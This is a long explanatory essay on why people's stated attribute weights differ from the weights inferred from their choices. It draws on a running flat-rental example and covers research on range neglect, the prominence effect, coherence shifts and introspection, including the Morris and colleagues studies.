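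| Weights | Choices predicted | Value of one square metre | Value of one minute less commuting |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 74% | $10 | $10 |
| Stated | 73% | $22.50 | $11.25 |
| Equal | 72% | $30 | $15 |

An error in the weight for price is especially harmful because it distorts the estimated willingness to pay for every other attribute. The flat-hunter gave rent 40 points instead of 50, and that error alone raises her apparent willingness to pay for any improvement by a quarter. When price is people's most important attribute and they give it too few points, they will seem too willing to pay for improvements. The MIT notes recommend asking more consumers because part-worths contain measurement error. That reduces random error, but if most people make the same mistake as the flat-hunter, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise while leaving it too high.

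Weights that predict a choice well can still fail to explain it. Suppose another renter pays no attention to floor area and wants as much daylight as possible. On her list, the larger flats all have more windows. A model with weights for rent, commute and area would predict her choices well, and might give a good estimate of how much more she would pay for the larger flats on the list. But she would be choosing them for their daylight, not their area. If a landlord added a windowless storeroom to a flat, the model would wrongly predict that she'd pay extra for it.

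To test the explanation, a researcher would have to show her large, dark flats and small, bright ones. No number of held-out choices from her original list would help, because every large flat on it is also bright.

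## Why describing and choosing give different weights

Stated and inferred weights can disagree even if a person knows exactly what she wants and answers honestly. The simplest reason is that she and the analyst have different attribute ranges in mind.

### A shorter list of flats

Suppose the flat-hunter's list no longer includes any flat above $1,100. Rents now run from $900 to $1,100, while commutes and floor areas vary as much as before. Each extra dollar of rent still lowers her utility by 0.005 points, but going from the lowest rent to the highest now lowers it by only 1 point instead of 3.

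| Attribute | Value of range, full list | Inferred weight | Value of range, shorter list | Inferred weight | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 3 | 50% | 1 | 25% | 40% |
| Commute | 2 | 33% | 2 | 50% | 30% |
| Floor area | 1 | 17% | 1 | 25% | 30% |

If she still divides her points 40, 30 and 30, the correlation between her stated and inferred weights drops from about 0.87 to −0.50. A researcher who saw only the shorter list would conclude that she has little insight into her own preferences, although neither her tastes nor her answer has changed.

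The error also affects recommendations. On the full list, her points imply that a minute less commuting is worth $11.25 of rent, close to the $10 it is worth to her. On the shorter list, the same points imply $3.75. An analyst who used that figure would advise her to rent a $900 flat 50 minutes from work instead of a $1,100 flat of the same size 20 minutes away, even though she would be happier in the second.

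*Range neglect* is the failure to adjust weights when an attribute's range changes. It makes the stated weight too high for an attribute whose range has narrowed and too low for one whose range has widened. Researchers can isolate it by changing only one attribute's range and asking for the weights again.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether students would adjust an attribute's weight when its range changed. The students weighed six attributes of flats and six of sites for a natural gas plant, then repeated both tasks with one range changed. For the flats, the highest number of break-ins per year was 20 in one version and 15 in the other. The students had explicit instructions to take ranges into account. In the 40 usable cases, the weight moved in the right direction 19 times, in the wrong direction 16 times and not at all 5 times. Only one revised weight was exactly right.

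Most of the required changes were small, so ordinary inconsistency might have hidden some real adjustment. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt therefore ran a much simpler experiment, with three cars that differed only in gas mileage and weight. They told participants that mileage counted twice as much as weight, then asked what should happen to this 2:1 ratio if someone found a way to double every car's mileage. The correct answer was 4:1. Of 34 people, five gave that answer and 24 said that nothing should change. A second group got instructions that presupposed a change, and two-thirds of its usable answers went in the wrong direction, though the wording may have confused people.

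### How far swing questions help

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights to an attribute's range, but by less than the theory requires. They measured this with an index that is 0 if the weights don't respond to the range and 1 if they respond fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects results from this and later experiments. Von Nitzsch and Weber's values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with an average of 0.34, and a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler had the same average.

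Gregory Fischer compared three ways of asking people how much attributes matter in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). According to Monat, the range sensitivity index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly and 0.62 with swing weighting, which asks about moves from an attribute's worst level to its best. It was between 0.63 and 0.78 when people made explicit trade-offs between attributes.

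Suppose the flat-hunter starts with perfectly accurate weights and then restates them for the shorter list. The table assumes that the index measures how far she moves the ratio of rent's weight to the other attributes' combined weight towards its correct value.

| Way of asking | Index | Rent weight she would state |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | 0.12 | 48% |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 37% |
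| Explicit trade-offs | 0.63–0.78 | 32–37% |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 25% |

Swing questions therefore remove much, but not all, of the problem. Fischer's explanation is that people take ranges into account more when a question makes them compare improvements on different attributes. Someone can call rent "very important" without thinking of any particular rent, but if she has to compare saving $200 with saving 40 minutes, she is almost certain to notice that $200 isn't much.

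Swing questions sometimes work even less well than this. Monat reports that Stewart and Ely used them in 1984 to weigh the results of pollution control and still found serious range neglect. They suspected that the weights reflected people's general attitudes rather than specific trade-offs.

Other evidence suggests that people respond to ranges more than these results indicate. *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* reports that range affected all five measures tested, including people's own ratings of importance. But people could respond to range and still not respond enough, so this finding is compatible with an index well below 1.

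People may adjust their weights only weakly to the stated range because they already have a range in mind when they hear the question. Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to range in five of six experiments from 1991. In the sixth, they used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skills that participants couldn't connect to anything they knew, and the weights changed substantially with the range. An experienced renter may ignore an analyst's endpoints because she already knows typical rents. But Monat also cites a 2005 study by Yeung and Soman in which people were more sensitive to range when an attribute was easier to evaluate, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

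Range neglect also affects inferred weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber compared direct judgements with a regression procedure and found that the regression weights also adjusted too little to the range, though the bias was smaller. Other experiments suggest that a given difference counts for more when the range is narrow. If $100 feels like more money on a list where rents differ by $200 than on one where they differ by $600, the flat-hunter's inferred rent weight will be above 25%. Her stated and inferred weights would then be closer together than the invented example suggests, because both would have adjusted too little.

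The practical damage is often limited. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' revised weights favoured a different option from the correctly revised ones in only 3 of the 40 cases. The risk is greatest when someone gives a high weight to an attribute that barely differs between the options. Monat describes a buyer who gives price a weight of 70% when choosing among cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If an analyst scores the cheapest car 10 for price and the most expensive 0, the cheapest wins easily, despite having the worst mileage and style. Full adjustment would cut price's weight to 18% and put the most expensive car first. With an adjustment index of 0.62, as in Fischer's swing-weighting result, price would have a weight of 51% and the cheapest car would still win narrowly.

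### What "important" can mean

The flat-hunter's weights of 40, 30 and 30 look wrong for both lists, but they would be right for another list. Suppose she was thinking of the whole city, where rents vary by $800, commutes by 60 minutes and floor areas by 60 square metres. Those ranges are worth 4, 3 and 3 points of utility to her. In that case she described her tastes accurately, and the analyst applied her weights to flats with different ranges.

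In 1990, William Goldstein distinguished a *global* interpretation of importance, which doesn't depend on the options at hand, from a *local* one, which does. According to Monat, Goldstein had graduate students evaluate flats while he varied the range of rents, and found that their weights changed with the range. He concluded that people don't hold consistently to a global interpretation. He also suggested that they might like one because other people can learn something about a person's preferences from a global weight without knowing which flats she has seen.

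Monat would deal with range neglect by accepting the global meaning instead of training people out of it. Each person draws on her own experience to choose which levels score 0 and 10, and the analyst scores every option on that scale. If the flat-hunter chose the city-wide ranges, her weights of 40, 30 and 30 would rank any list of flats correctly. This works only if people can report the range behind their answers. Von Nitzsch and Weber's evidence on this is discouraging, because weights based on an intuitive range were no better in their study than weights elicited over other ranges. People may have only a vague range in mind, or a different one each time they answer.

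A single number can't capture an attribute's global importance if the attribute's value doesn't rise evenly. *Attribute Value Functions as Global Interpretations of Attribute Importance* argues that research on how global and local importance are related has been inconclusive because it relies on such numbers. The paper proposes estimating how a person's value changes across the levels of each attribute. Suppose another renter values extra space at 0.05 points per square metre up to 60 square metres, but only 0.01 beyond that. Widening the range from 40–60 to 40–90 square metres raises the difference in value between the smallest and largest sizes from 1 point to 1.3. An analyst who assumed that every square metre was worth the same would expect 2.5.

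"Important" can also mean "what made the difference". In 1968 the marketing researchers James Myers and Mark Alpert used the term *determinant* for attributes that drive a purchase. An attribute can matter a great deal to someone without affecting her choice if every option is equally good on it. A renter may truthfully call fire safety her top priority, but if all the flats on her list have working fire alarms, her choice among them can't show it. Her stated weight for safety will then be far higher than the inferred one.

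The reverse can happen with minor attributes. In the logit example, the differences in rent and commute between flats A and B cancel out for the flat-hunter, so her preference for B comes from floor area, the least important attribute on her list. If she picks B and someone asks what mattered, she can accurately answer "the extra space". A person who remembers many such close decisions might well give minor attributes more points than their weights justify, which is the usual pattern in stated weights.

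Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues similarly distinguish how readily an attribute comes to mind, how relevant it is to a person's values and desires, and how much it determines their judgement given the levels on offer. A researcher can test whether stated and inferred importance disagree because they mean different things by asking the same people about the same attributes in different words, such as "How important is fire safety to you?" and "How much do these flats differ in fire safety?" If the combined answers match people's choices better than the first answer alone, the first question was measuring something other than the importance inferred from their choices.

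### Choosing, matching and rating

Even when the ranges are fixed and nobody is asked about importance, weights can change with the task. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) gave people problems with only two options and two attributes. In one, a government is considering two road safety programmes. Programme X would reduce casualties to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and Programme Y would reduce them to 570 a year at a cost of $12 million.

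One group chose between the programmes, and 67% chose X. The researchers gave other people only three of the four numbers and asked what the missing one would have to be to make the programmes equally good. Suppose X's cost is missing and somebody fills in $40 million. She thinks X at $40 million is as good as Y, so at its actual cost of $55 million she should prefer Y. Only 4% of the answers in this matching task implied a preference for X.

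Choosing X means spending an extra $43 million to prevent 70 casualties, or about $614,000 each. Roughly two-thirds of the people who chose were willing to pay that price, but almost none of the people who matched were. Both groups faced the same programmes and the same ranges, so neither range neglect nor the word "important" can explain the difference.

This is the *prominence effect*, in which the attribute people regard as most important gets more weight in choice than in matching. Here, casualties are the prominent attribute. Someone choosing between the options can decide on the principle that lives come before money. That principle doesn't help her fill in a missing cost, because she has to decide how much money the lives are worth.

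*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* traces the effect to the goal of the task. It proposes that people give the prominent attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. Three studies supported the idea and extended it to other tasks, including two that decision analysts widely use to measure preferences.

Stated weights will probably be lower on the main attribute than weights inferred from choices, because dividing 100 points among attributes requires a person to judge amounts, which makes it more like matching than choosing. Suppose the flat-hunter's utility describes how she matches, but rent counts 50% more when she chooses. Her choices would imply weights of 60, 27 and 13, and a minute less commuting would seem to be worth $6.67. An accurate report of her matching weights would be 50, 33 and 17. This would help explain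 why stated weights tend to be flatter than inferred ones, but it is an extrapolation, since nobody in the road safety experiment stated any weights.

The difference doesn't show which task gives the wrong weights. Matching also distorts them, because people tend to give extra weight to whichever attribute is measured in the same units as their answer, as the Las Vegas gamblers did when they priced their bets.

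People can also weigh attributes differently when they rate options than when they choose between them. Lee and Hare (2021), in *Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions*, analysed six datasets in which people first rated snack foods one at a time and then chose between pairs of them. The relative importance of attributes such as taste and healthiness differed between the two tasks. They also tested models of how people build up evidence for one option over the other until they are ready to choose. Models that kept each attribute's importance the same in both tasks fitted the choices, response times and confidence reports less well than models that let it differ, and failed to reproduce some basic patterns in the choices.

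Both sets of weights in this analysis are inferred, so people's difficulty in describing themselves can't explain a difference between them. The result also means that a ratings-based conjoint study and a choice-based one could produce different weights for the same person, and her stated weights couldn't match both. But the result comes from a preprint, and the published version presents the same datasets mainly as evidence that models need information about individual attributes, whether or not importance changes between tasks. The evidence for a shift is therefore weaker than the evidence for the prominence effect, and it doesn't establish which way stated weights should generally err.

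### Weights that follow the decision

Weights may shift while a person is deciding. *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (Lee and Holyoak, 2021) describes a view in which people adjust both their evaluations of attributes and the importance they give them to fit the option they are starting to favour. If the flat-hunter begins to favour flat B, which is cheaper and larger than A but further from work, rent and floor area should start to seem more important to her and the commute less important, and the decision should feel easier.

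Lee and Holyoak tested whether choosing between options changes how people evaluate them. In their main experiment, they analysed data from 50 people who rated 100 snacks on scales from 1 to 100 for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition. The participants then chose between snacks in 50 pairs and rated all of them again. The chosen snack's lead over the rejected one grew by an average of 2.82 points in overall appeal and 1.04 in pleasure. Its lead in nutrition grew by 0.56, which could easily have been chance. The overall shift was larger when the two snacks' initial ratings were close.

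Some of this shift could be a statistical illusion. A person's first rating of a snack contains random error, so she will sometimes rate it too low, choose it anyway, and rate it higher the second time without having changed her mind. Researchers can measure this illusion by having a control group rate everything twice *before* choosing. Lee and Holyoak cite several studies in which the shift was larger when the choice came between the two ratings, which suggests that choosing has an effect of its own.

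In four further experiments, the researchers inserted a different task between the first two rounds of ratings. Some tasks involved comparing snacks and others required no comparison, but all produced the same general pattern. Just thinking about the options seems to be enough to produce it. A survey that asks people to evaluate sixteen flats before stating their weights may therefore change the weights it is meant to measure.

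None of these experiments measured importance directly. Lee and Holyoak rely on earlier work for the claim that importance shifts too. If it does, a weight stated after a choice will be too high for the attributes on which the chosen option was better and too low for the others. The cleanest test would measure stated importance before and after a choice, with a control group that gives both answers before choosing.

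The later answers would not necessarily be worse. Lee and Holyoak think people refine their judgements by considering the options, and ratings made after the choices fit those choices better than the earlier ratings did. But people who were talking themselves into a decision would produce the same pattern. New choices could distinguish the two explanations. If the later weights are more accurate, they should predict the person's choices between flats she has never seen, whereas weights that merely justify flat B should predict little beyond her preference for it.

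The same question arises about the students in Reilly and Doherty's job study, whose importance ratings were more accurate after the task than before it. Learning is the more plausible explanation there, because the students assessed many different jobs, and shifts in favour of one job would mostly have cancelled out shifts in favour of another.

### Answers that have to look good

People may also give more points to attributes that are admirable to care about, and fewer to those that are embarrassing to care about, because they know their answers reflect on them. A renter who wants an address that will impress her friends may rate "neighbourhood safety" highly and prestige near the bottom. Brookhouse, Guion and Doherty argued in a 1986 paper that this kind of response bias is one source of the discrepancy between stated weights and regression weights.

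People can hide an unflattering motive more easily when they choose between whole options than when they state how much each attribute matters. Someone who picks a flat at a prestigious address can tell herself and the researcher that she liked the kitchen. Inferred weights are therefore less vulnerable to social desirability bias, though not immune to it, since a respondent who sees a clearly virtuous option may choose it to look good.

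To isolate social desirability, a researcher has to measure or change how good it looks to care about an attribute, without changing anything else. One way is to ask a separate group how favourably they would regard someone who cared about each attribute. If people overstate how much they care about the attributes this group approves of and understate how much they care about the ones it disapproves of, social desirability is probably part of the reason. Another way is to compare anonymous answers with answers given to an interviewer.

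Without a test of this kind, researchers can mistakenly blame embarrassment for a gap that has another cause, such as the range of salaries the MBA students had in mind when they ranked salary sixth. Embarrassment would be a much more convincing explanation if the students still gave salary too little weight when comparing two specific salaries with two specific locations.

People may also state weights that justify a preference they already have. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had people evaluate a male or female applicant for the job of police chief. The applicant was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated but not streetwise. Participants rated education as more important when the male applicant had it than when he lacked it, but they did not do the same for the female applicant. They could favour the man by changing what the job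 required, without misjudging anyone's qualifications.

Because the researchers varied the applicants' sex and credentials independently, the difference in weights reflects which applicant had the education, not a real advantage of education for police work. Participants' stated weights moved towards whatever the favoured applicant was good at, much as they would in a coherence shift, but here the preference came from something participants didn't list as a criterion. They may well have believed their own ratings. In a further experiment, discrimination disappeared when people committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

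Committing early works only if people know roughly what the options are like, since otherwise range neglect recurs. Before an analyst asks the flat-hunter to divide her points, he could tell her that rents run from $900 to $1,100, commutes from 10 to 50 minutes and floor areas from 40 to 60 square metres, without showing her any complete flat. She would then know the ranges she needs to give a meaningful answer, but would not yet have a favourite flat to defend.

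## Whether people know what drove their choices

Telling the flat-hunter the ranges before she divides her points will only help if she knows what she cares about. She might divide them according to what sensible renters are supposed to want, but pick a flat for other reasons. Psychologists have argued for half a century about whether people know what drives their choices. The best recent evidence suggests that people often know fairly well how much weight they give each attribute, at least when they choose between options with clearly labelled attributes.

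### The case against introspection

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their account, someone explaining a choice works out what would plausibly lead a person to choose that way, though she may feel that she is recalling how she made it. Her explanation will be right only if the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

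In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected it, virtually everyone said no, and many seemed worried by the question. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that position, unlike knit or weave, doesn't seem like a good reason to prefer a pair of stockings.

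Nisbett and Wilson accept that people often explain themselves correctly, but they count a correct explanation as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the person's situation. By this standard, the correlation of 0.87 between the flat-hunter's stated and true weights is weak evidence of introspection by itself. If a stranger who knows only that she is looking for a flat would also guess 40, 30 and 30, her answer shows no special knowledge of herself.

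Nisbett and Bellows applied this test by having women read a long file about a candidate for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the candidate on four qualities, then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such details would influence their own judgements. The researchers measured the real effect of a detail by comparing the average ratings of readers who were given it and readers who were not.

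| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports were accurate only for intelligence, and the observers did just as well on that quality, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people know that good grades make a person seem intelligent. For the other three qualities, readers and observers made much the same mistakes, which suggests that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people.

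Nisbett and Wilson conceded that nearly all the older studies comparing stated weights with regression weights had found some agreement. But most of the participants were stockbrokers or clinical psychologists, whose training had taught them how much weight each cue should get. A stockbroker who remembers those lessons can give fairly accurate weights without observing himself. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed "causal theory controls", in which researchers also ask people for their weights before they see any cases, or ask what weights a typical colleague would use. A stockbroker's account of a colleague's weights might predict his own decisions as well as his account of his own weights does. Harries's recognition test, in which doctors tried to find their own weights among their colleagues', is a step towards such a control.

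### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

The well-known stocking experiment provides limited evidence about attribute weights, because the stockings did not differ on any attribute and so the weights could not have affected the choice. Someone can be unaware that she favours the last thing she looks at and still know that she cares more about rent than about floor area.

Nisbett and Wilson pointed out some weaknesses. People who denied that position had influenced them may have been trying not to look foolish. In other experiments, people may have been right that something else mattered more than the detail the researchers had varied. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

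Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, raised the more fundamental objections that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, and had defined causes in a way that denied people access to them. The job application study illustrates the second problem. The effect of the spilled coffee was a difference between two groups of readers, and each reader saw only one version of the file, so she had no way to find out how she would have rated the candidate after reading the other version.

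Averaging across readers can also hide accurate reports. Suppose half of them liked a candidate more for being clumsy, the other half liked the candidate less, and all of them reported this correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so the analysis would not show that the readers were right about themselves. Each correlation in the table is also based on only five details, so a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Smith and Miller reanalysed this experiment and concluded that it contained clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. They recommended asking under what conditions people have access, instead of whether they have it at all.

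Comparing people's accounts of their choices with observers' accounts tests the argument, so the charge that no evidence could refute it seems too harsh. If people describe their own choices better than well-informed strangers can, popular theories alone can't explain their accuracy.

#### What people were paying attention to

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) offered an answer to Smith and Miller's question about conditions. They proposed that people can accurately report information they were paying attention to, provided they still remember it. If asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer and may get it wrong. While reading a listing, the flat-hunter may think "fifty minutes is too far", and she can report that thought. She has probably never thought "the commute gets a third of the weight", so she has to infer the weight she gave it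 from what she remembers.

Ericsson and Simon were wary of general questions asked after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?" By then people have forgotten most of the trials, and their later decisions may have become automatic. But they accepted that someone who knowingly follows the same procedure every time could report it directly. For example, a renter who always takes the cheapest flat should be able to say so easily.

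Ericsson and Simon also thought the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are focusing on, what they feel, how they evaluate things and what they plan to do. In Ericsson and Simon's model, people hold this kind of information in short-term memory and can report it. Ericsson and Simon complained that the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed provided little data on what people had been attending to.

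One of Ericsson and Simon's examples shows how easily a researcher can mistake guesswork for unconscious knowledge. In an experiment by Verplanck and Oskamp, people sorted illustrated cards into two piles and said which rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct or nearly correct rule on only 48.4% of trials. They seemed to know more than they could say. But someone who has no idea of the rule still gets half the cards right. If people know the answer on a share k of the trials, the share of correct placements is

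k + (1 − k)/2

Setting this equal to 0.718 gives a k of 0.436, so people knew the answer slightly less often than they stated the rule. Dulany and O'Connell, who made this correction, also repeated the experiment, and people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks challenged the wider belief that unconscious influences often bias people's decisions. They set out a framework for evaluating such claims and applied it to three large bodies of research, including work on multiple-cue judgement, in which people combine several pieces of information, as the flat-hunter combines rent, commute and area. Rakow's paper on self-insight was a commentary on their article. In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell noted that many commentators offered further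 support for their position.

Weak evidence for unconscious influences doesn't show that people know how much weight they give each attribute. To test that, researchers need enough choices from each person to estimate her weights separately, and her own account of them to compare with the estimates.

### A hundred choices between homes

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of this kind, each with 300 Americans recruited online. In two, people chose between hypothetical homes to rent. In the third, they chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Everyone made 100 choices, each between two options shown in a table of nine attributes. For homes, these included size, kitchen quality and the amount of traffic nearby. People had to wait seven seconds before each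 choice, so they wouldn't just click through. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would have to describe it afterwards.

Many earlier researchers had assumed that everyone uses a full weighted sum. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three simplifying rules:

- The person considers only one attribute.
- She decides which attributes count and gives them all equal weight.
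- She notices which option is better on each attribute but ignores by how much.

In the logit example, a renter who looks only at the commute would choose flat A, because it is 20 minutes closer to work than flat B. If she gave all three attributes equal weight and counted advantages, she would choose B, which is cheaper and larger.

People can combine some of these rules, which gives six possible methods, including the full weighted sum. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and calculated how probable each method was, penalizing the more flexible methods, which can fit almost any set of choices. They then averaged the weights from the six methods, giving the more probable methods more influence. In tests on simulated people whose methods and weights were known, the procedure identified the right rules for more than 80% of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

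Only 40% of the real participants used the full weighted sum, which helps explain why Morris and colleagues distrust earlier research on self-knowledge. If a researcher fits the wrong model to someone's choices, that person's accurate self-description can look mistaken.

After making their choices, participants described their weights in three ways. They rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices". They also ticked the attributes they had cared about and picked the one they had used most. The researchers averaged these answers in the same way as the fitted weights. So if a person's choices clearly followed one attribute, her score depended on whether she had picked that attribute, not on how she had rated the other eight. This scoring is generous, because people tend to overrate minor attributes. But Morris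 and colleagues report that other ways of analysing the weights gave similar results.

### How accurate the reports were

The table shows the average correlation between each person's stated and fitted weights.

| Choices | People analysed | Everyone | Without people who used one attribute | Top three attributes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
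| Homes, new pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

These correlations are higher than most of those in the older studies, and much higher than experts expected. Before publishing, Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. Senior academics' predictions were the least accurate, averaging 0.32.

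People with very simple strategies account for only a small part of the high averages. Around half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, and they got a perfect correlation if they named it. If they made up exactly half the sample, their average correlation would have been about 0.85 in the first home study and 0.90 in the second, roughly what one would expect if nine in ten named the right attribute. The other half also had high correlations, as the fourth column shows.

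People may also know only which attributes they ignored, and that alone can raise the correlation. Morris and colleagues therefore left out every attribute that a person reported giving almost no weight. The average correlations were still 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51. They were also fairly high for the three attributes with the most weight, but a correlation across only three attributes is a very rough measure for any one person.

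Accuracy was clearly lower for films, but some of the drop may come from the fitted weights rather than from people's self-knowledge. The researchers could design pairs of homes that differed substantially on every attribute, but for films they had to use the ratings that real films had received. Films with a good plot often have good dialogue too, and this overlap makes the inferred weights less precise.

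People were less reliable about how they had combined the attributes. Participants said how well a description of each simplifying rule matched what they had done. In the home studies, 35% and 36% were right about all three rules, and in the film study 47% were, compared with about 17% expected from random answers. The decision scientists had predicted 36%, almost exactly the result for homes. An analyst can therefore put more trust in a renter's account of what mattered than in her account of how she combined the attributes.

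### Strangers who watched every choice

Morris and colleagues then ran a more demanding version of the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They matched each of several hundred new participants, the observers, with one person from the first home study or the film study. Each observer saw the same 100 pairs, learned which option that person had picked each time, and had to press the same button. Afterwards, observers answered the same questions about that person's weights and rules. They earned more money for more accurate answers, a bonus the original participants had not received.

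| Choices | People describing themselves | Observers describing them |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

People described their own weights better than observers did, and were more likely to identify the right combination of rules. These observers had seen every choice, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's had only a summary. The result therefore meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness, and is strong evidence against the idea that self-reports are just popular theories. All nine attributes of a home are plausible reasons for choosing it, so no one can tell from plausibility alone which ones a particular renter used.

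In the home study, observers described strangers more accurately than the decision scientists had expected people to describe themselves. Anyone who watches a person choose may therefore be able to learn much of what she knows about her own weights.

The remaining advantage may not come from introspection. A renter may have known for years that she can't stand a small kitchen, and could have repeated this without noticing anything about her last 100 choices. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for such private knowledge. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of it and found none. Observers were no more accurate when demographically similar to the person they watched, and people with more experience choosing homes or films were no better at describing themselves. But demographic similarity is a weak test, since two women of the same age and background can want very different kitchens.

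It would be more informative to ask people for their weights before the task, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested in 1977. If those answers matched the later choices just as well, people's accuracy would probably come from what they already knew about themselves. The flat-hunter's answer is useful to an analyst advising her if it is accurate and specific to her, whether she got it by introspection or by remembering the last flat she regretted.

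Researchers have also compared reports with choices in language models, whose preferences they can set in advance. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two models to choose according to random attribute weights. The weights the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those inferred from their choices. After training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75.

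### Conditions that favour accuracy

Participants in the studies of homes and films had several advantages over a renter with a stack of listings, including an instruction to notice how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson had said that their experiments couldn't show that people would still be inaccurate if they were told to pay careful attention to their own thinking. Morris and colleagues did tell their participants to pay attention, but had no comparison group without the instruction, so its effect is unknown. People who haven't been given that instruction may explain their choices less accurately.

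The tables also named every attribute, and the questions afterwards listed the same nine. In a real search, the light in a photograph or the agent's manner might influence the flat-hunter. She may not think of either as a reason, and a questionnaire about rent, commute and area wouldn't remind her. Morris and colleagues agree that people may find attributes harder to report when the options present them less explicitly. Their studies also can't show whether people notice influences like the position of the stockings, because the researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and options and asked only about the nine attributes.

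Making many low-stakes choices in a row may encourage people to use simple rules, which are easy to remember and report. Few people would rent a real home based on one attribute, but about half the participants in the home studies chose that way. They may have accurately described how they got through 100 tables, but not what they would want in a place to live. This matters more to an analyst than whether people know what drove their choices, because the flat-hunter wants advice about real flats.

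The researchers also excluded between 16% and 22% of each sample before comparing stated and fitted weights. Most of the criteria were ordinary checks on attention and understanding, but they also removed people who gave incoherent answers about which levels they preferred. Excluding these people makes the two sets of weights easier to compare, but it probably also removes some of the least accurate reports. Accuracy should be somewhat lower in a survey that has to use everyone's answers.

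Even accurate reports may not be good enough for setting prices. In the first home study, stated and fitted weights differed by an average of 0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the flat-hunter's weight for rent is 1, her weight for floor area is about 0.33. If she overstated the weight for floor area by 0.13 and got the weight for rent exactly right, an extra square metre would seem to be worth about $14 of rent instead of $10. An error of 0.21, the average in the film study, would make it about $16.

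#### Some people were much more accurate than others

Individuals' accuracy about what drove their choices ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues found that none of the measures they tested, including reasoning ability, attention, experience and questionnaires about self-reflection, reliably predicted accuracy. Differences in choice method, model fit and understanding of the questions explained at most about a quarter of the variation. So an analyst can't find the people with the best self-knowledge by asking who feels most self-aware.

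Some of this variation must be noise, since each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes. Someone with a true correlation of 0.75 could easily score anywhere from 0.17 to 0.94 if those nine were a random sample of the things she cares about. Morris and colleagues suggest testing people twice to see how much of the variation remains. Until someone does, one poor score is weak evidence that a person doesn't know her own priorities. It would be safer to check her stated weights against a few of her choices.

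### A contrary result about food

Farber's (2026) undergraduate thesis at Claremont McKenna College, *What You Bring to the Table*, reports very different results. In it, 471 students and paid online participants made 27 choices between pairs of foods that varied on nine attributes, and also ranked the attributes. Only 61 people (12.9%) gave their top rank to the attribute that their choices suggested was most important to them. With nine attributes, about 52 (11%) would match by chance. Farber concludes that people had limited insight into their food choices.

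The 11% baseline is correct if either the stated or the inferred top attributes are spread evenly. If most people name taste, and taste also drives many of their choices, more than 11% should match by chance. The 12.9% could then be below chance, which would suggest a systematic difference between the ranking and the choices.

A match rate this low means that at least one of the two measures was poor, but doesn't show which. Suppose people's rankings put the right attribute first with probability s, the analysis of their choices identifies it with probability q, and any errors are independent and fall evenly on the other eight attributes. The expected match rate is

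q × s + (1 − q)(1 − s)/8

If people were right 90% of the time, a match rate of 12.9% would mean the analysis was right only 13% of the time. If the analysis was right half the time, people would have been right only 15% of the time.

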